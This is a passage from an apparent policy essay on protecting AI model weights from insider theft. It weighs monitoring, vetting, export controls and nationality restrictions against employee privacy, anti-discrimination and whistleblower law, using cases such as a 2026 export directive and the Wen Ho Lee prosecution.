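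Compartmentation intrudes less on private life than vetting does, but it restricts people more at work. Researchers can't get advice from a colleague outside their compartment, even one who solved the same problem last year, and they may struggle to show a future employer what they did. Managers who control access to a compartment can also quietly sideline people they find difficult.

### What a private employer may do

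US law gives employees little protection from monitoring on company computers. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 forbids many kinds of interception but makes an exception for consent, which companies commonly require as a condition of using their systems. Some states add protections. New York requires employers to give written notice of electronic monitoring at hiring, and California generally forbids recording a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone in it.

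European courts examine the employer's reasons more closely. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's private messages on a work account. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that the Romanian courts had failed to protect him because they hadn't properly considered whether the employer had warned him or could have used a less intrusive method.

Lie detector tests are the clearest example of a measure that governments may use but that is mostly off limits to companies. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or requesting a test. A company investigating a specific loss, including industrial espionage, may ask an employee to take a test if the employee had access and the company reasonably suspects them. It can't dismiss that person on the result alone. Government employers are exempt, and federal agencies may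 also test the staff of some defence and intelligence contractors.

AI companies probably lose little from the ban on polygraph tests. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a US National Research Council report, considers a workforce of 10,000 that includes ten spies. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. Monitoring software has the same problem when it searches for something very rare. The SL5 draft lets a company suspend someone's access when "risk indicators" appear, so the company needs a fast way to clear people. A suspension also shouldn't go on someone's record as a finding of guilt.

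A private company also can't grant a government security clearance. As RAND explains, an applicant needs a federal agency as a sponsor and official duties that require classified information. Agencies can then search records that companies can't see. PolicyRisk's summary of the federal law on continuous vetting lists terrorist and criminal watchlists among the sources, along with commercial data and social media.

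Government vetting carries duties that a private scheme may lack. Under the law that PolicyRisk summarises, agencies must give a person 120 days' notice before beginning these reviews. ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024), from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, require agencies to treat people fairly and respectfully and to avoid unlawful discrimination. Federal employees who lose a clearance can usually appeal within the government. Most private employees in the United States work at will, so a company can remove someone over a doubt it doesn't explain, unless a contract or a specific law prevents it. The constitutional limits on government searches also don't apply to private companies.

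Discrimination law limits how companies can restrict access to model weights. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids larger employers to discriminate by national origin. A separate immigration law protects citizens, refugees and many permanent residents from discrimination by citizenship status. Both laws make exceptions for nationality rules that the government imposes. A company that chooses on its own to keep Chinese-born staff away from its weights cannot rely on those exceptions. A rule against everyone on a temporary visa is legally easier to defend, because those employees have less protection against discrimination by citizenship.

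Misreading the export rules can also be expensive. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 in penalties after the Justice Department concluded that the company's export-compliance checks had discriminated against some non-citizens who had a right to work there.

Neutral rules can also burden some employees more than others. Under a rule that requires staff to report foreign contacts, an engineer whose parents live in Shanghai has one to report every week, while a colleague from Ohio may have none. The company should therefore define a reportable contact narrowly, for example as contact with a foreign official or with anyone who asks about the work.

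### Deemed exports and the control on weights

Export law can restrict what a company shows its own staff. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs most US export controls, sets out the rule on deemed exports in *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A conversation or a look at a screen can be a release. The regulations treat US permanent residents and recognised refugees like citizens for this purpose.

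The rule doesn't cover published information or the results of fundamental research. Access to properly encrypted technology isn't a release if the person can't decrypt it, so a foreign technician could look after encrypted backups of weights without a licence.

In January 2025 the Bureau extended these controls to the weights of advanced models. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the new control covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, roughly double the number used to train the most advanced models at the time. Exporting such weights to any country would require a licence, but companies based in the United States or 18 partner countries would be exempt if they stored the weights securely. The Bureau would normally refuse licences to companies based elsewhere.

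The rule was much less strict for employees. *Regional stability*, in the eCFR (the government's online copy of its regulations), exempts deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies based in those same countries. An American company could therefore let an Iranian or Chinese engineer on its permanent staff work with the weights without a licence. A visiting academic or short-term contractor of the same nationality would not have qualified.

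Companies never had to comply in practice. Two days before the compliance date, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced that the government would withdraw the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it. A year later, however, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditors, found that Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to rescind the rule, which remained legally in effect. The licence exception for weights was still in the Code of Federal Regulations on 7 August 2026, according to eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*.

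Companies are still subject to a rule that the government has promised not to enforce. The law firm Pillsbury points out that the government has five years to bring a case, so a later administration might try to penalise transfers made now. A cautious company may therefore deny more foreigners, especially contractors, access to weights than the rule requires. Those people would have no official decision to challenge.

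### The directive of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive about two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive required the company to suspend all access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign-national employees. The company turned both models off for all customers to be sure of complying.

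The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic said the demonstration it had seen uncovered only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. The company had an interest in playing the problem down, but the government hasn't published evidence that would let outsiders check its account. Gold (2026) reported for CNN in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the warning about the jailbreak came from Amazon.

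The government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again after about two weeks and lifted the controls on 30 June. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that Commerce reserved the right to bring them back, though Gold's account doesn't include this.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known use of US export controls against a particular leading AI model. The directive went further than the 2025 rule because it had no exemption for permanent employees and restricted the use of a model. The 2025 rule's guidelines for data centres, in a copy kept by CustomsMobile, specifically left customers free to query models over the internet.

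Customers had used Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only through Anthropic's machines and had never held the weights, so the episode provides no evidence about whether foreign staff steal weights or whether excluding them would prevent theft. The stated worry was that the models might help hackers.

The Fable 5 case shows how widely a nationality rule can spread when a company can't sort people by nationality. Anthropic had described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and Americans lost access too. A nationality rule for access to weights would work differently, because employers have to check every employee's right to work and so already know who most of their foreign employees are. The service could stay up, and the whole burden would fall on perhaps a few dozen people. An engineer on an H-1B work visa who lost a job this way would normally have at most 60 days to find another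 employer, change status or leave the country.

The speed of the order also matters. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe models, but under a law with a transparent and fair process. Companies and employees have few ways to challenge an export order in court because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual law on judicial review. They can still bring constitutional claims, but these take far longer than 18 days.

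Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to government-approved partners. The company said this kind of process shouldn't "become the long-term default" (Associated Press, 2026). Approval lists avoid an explicit nationality rule, but outsiders can't tell why officials turned someone down.

### Publishing weights and code

A company that keeps its own weights secret doesn't violate anyone's First Amendment rights, because the amendment restrains the government. A government order that forbids a willing company or researcher to publish weights is a harder case.

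The best-known precedent concerns encryption. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed an export licence. He sued in 1995, and a federal court ruled the next year that source code is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court struck down the licensing rules because they let officials block publication in advance, without firm deadlines or adequate court review.

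*Bernstein v. United States* did not settle the matter, though people often cite it as if it had. The Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case, so the panel's decision no longer counted as precedent, and the government then loosened its rules before the court could decide again. The regulations still contain an odd distinction from that period, under which export controls do not cover a printed book of encryption source code but can cover the same code on a disk.

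Later rulings give code some protection, but less than they give an essay. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code is speech, yet upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It reasoned that the government may regulate what a program does if the rule doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary.

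No appeals court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech. The argument from *Junger* fits them poorly, since people don't read weights to learn what their author thinks. But researchers do study published weights to find out how models work, and releasing weights lets others check scientific claims. Courts seem most likely to follow *Corley*. They might then accept a narrow ban on publishing weights that would give many people a dangerous ability, but reject a licensing system for all large models.

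The 2025 control avoided the question because it restricted only private transfers and didn't apply to models whose weights the developer had published. Someone who posted stolen weights would have a much weaker claim than Bernstein, who had written his own program. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), California's Supreme Court held that a judge can order a person to stop posting a trade secret without violating the First Amendment.

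### Employees who want to raise an alarm

Compartmentation can leave a worried employee with only part of the evidence. A tester may see that a model behaves dangerously without knowing whether another team has fixed the problem, and the rules forbid her to ask. If she tells a journalist, compartmentation also makes her easier to identify. Investigators may need only an afternoon to trace a leaked document if eight people could open it and the system recorded each visit, whereas a leak is hard to trace when 2,000 people had access.

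Monitoring for insider threats can also flag critics. In the control that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, NIST advises security teams to use personnel records because disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often come before insider crimes. Someone who has spent six months objecting to a company's safety decisions would fit that description. NIST adds that using these records raises privacy concerns, and it recommends getting legal advice.

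Confidentiality terms can do more than surveillance to deter staff from speaking out. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released former employees from the promise. The agreement protected the company's reputation and had little to do with the security of its weights.

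Current US law protects some disclosures regardless of what the employee has signed. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. Under federal rules, companies also may not stop employees from reporting securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

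These laws help less when something is dangerous but legal. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, fills part of the gap. It protects employees of frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, but only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents and they report to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company. It does not protect disclosures to the press. The act also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

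Government help with vetting could make this worse if it came through classified contracts, one of the routes Thiergart and colleagues mention. An employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement usually risks dismissal and a lawsuit, but one who gives classified information to a reporter risks prison. A company that takes this route should first agree with the government on which officials its staff may approach about safety, and make sure those officials have the necessary clearances.

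### The Wen Ho Lee case

Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American citizen, worked on nuclear weapons codes at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In the late 1990s, investigators believed that China had obtained the design of an American warhead, and they focused on him. The laboratory dismissed him in March 1999, and in December prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling secret information. They never charged him with spying. He spent nine months in jail awaiting trial, mostly in solitary confinement.

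In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count, and prosecutors dropped the other 58. Judge James Parker apologised to him in court for the way the government had held him. Robert Vrooman, the laboratory's former head of counterintelligence, said investigators had singled Lee out because of his ethnicity, which officials denied. In 2006 the government and five news organisations agreed to pay Lee about $1.6 million to settle a lawsuit over leaks of his personal information.

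Lee wasn't blameless. He had moved large files of weapons code from a secure network to an open one and copied some of them to portable tapes, several of which investigators never found. The laboratory had good reason to want to detect this, and a system that recorded or blocked large transfers from the secure network would have caught the copying when it happened, whoever did it. The investigators instead started with a suspect and discovered the copying years later.

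### Two measures tested

The case for restricting people is strong because employees such as Linwei Ding at Google have stolen secrets, and network barriers do little to stop them. A company that did not scrutinize its staff at all would remain exposed to this kind of theft.

Human-rights courts judge such restrictions by asking whether the measure has a legitimate aim, whether it works, whether something milder would work as well, and whether the benefit outweighs the remaining harm. American courts don't hold private employers to this general test, but a company can apply it anyway.

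A company might record everything staff do on the machines that hold the weights, which can expose an insider whom the network barriers would miss. Recording only commands that copy whole files would be less intrusive, but a thief could write a program that reads the weights a little at a time. Full recording is a modest intrusion if staff know about it and it covers only their activity on these machines. Investigators should have to note a reason before they open someone's records. The company may need to keep the records for a year or so, because a slow theft can take months.

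The same rule fails if the company extends it to all 5,000 employees' chat messages. Most of those employees can't reach the weights, so the extra recording would do little to protect the weights. It would also expose far more of employees' private lives and discourage anyone with a complaint from raising it.

Now take a rule that no foreign national may have access to the weights. Suppose 200 people have access and 80 of them are foreign nationals. Suppose also that one in 1,000 of the foreigners and one in 10,000 of the citizens would steal the weights for a state. These rates are invented, and deliberately assume that foreigners are ten times as risky. The chance that the group includes at least one thief is then about 9%:

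1 − 0.999^80 × 0.9999^120 ≈ 0.09

Excluding all the foreigners lowers the chance to about 1.2%, so the rule could work. But suppose the company instead cuts the list to the 20 people who most need access, with the same mix of nationalities. The chance falls to about 0.9%:

1 − 0.999^8 × 0.9999^12 ≈ 0.009

RAND's benchmarks already limit copying of the weights to about 20 people, so a well-protected company would have to cut its list to that size anyway. That cut protects the weights slightly better than the nationality rule and excludes nobody because of their nationality, though many citizens would lose access too. The nationality rule therefore fails the test of necessity, at least while the list is long. Once only 20 people are left, excluding the remaining eight foreigners would lower the chance from 0.9% to about 0.1%, and a company facing a top-priority operation by a state might want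 that reduction too. The calculation overstates the rule's benefit, however, because a state that can't use a foreign national can try to recruit a citizen. With only 20 people, the company can also interview each of them about debts, threats and pressure on relatives, and it would learn much more from that than from their nationality.
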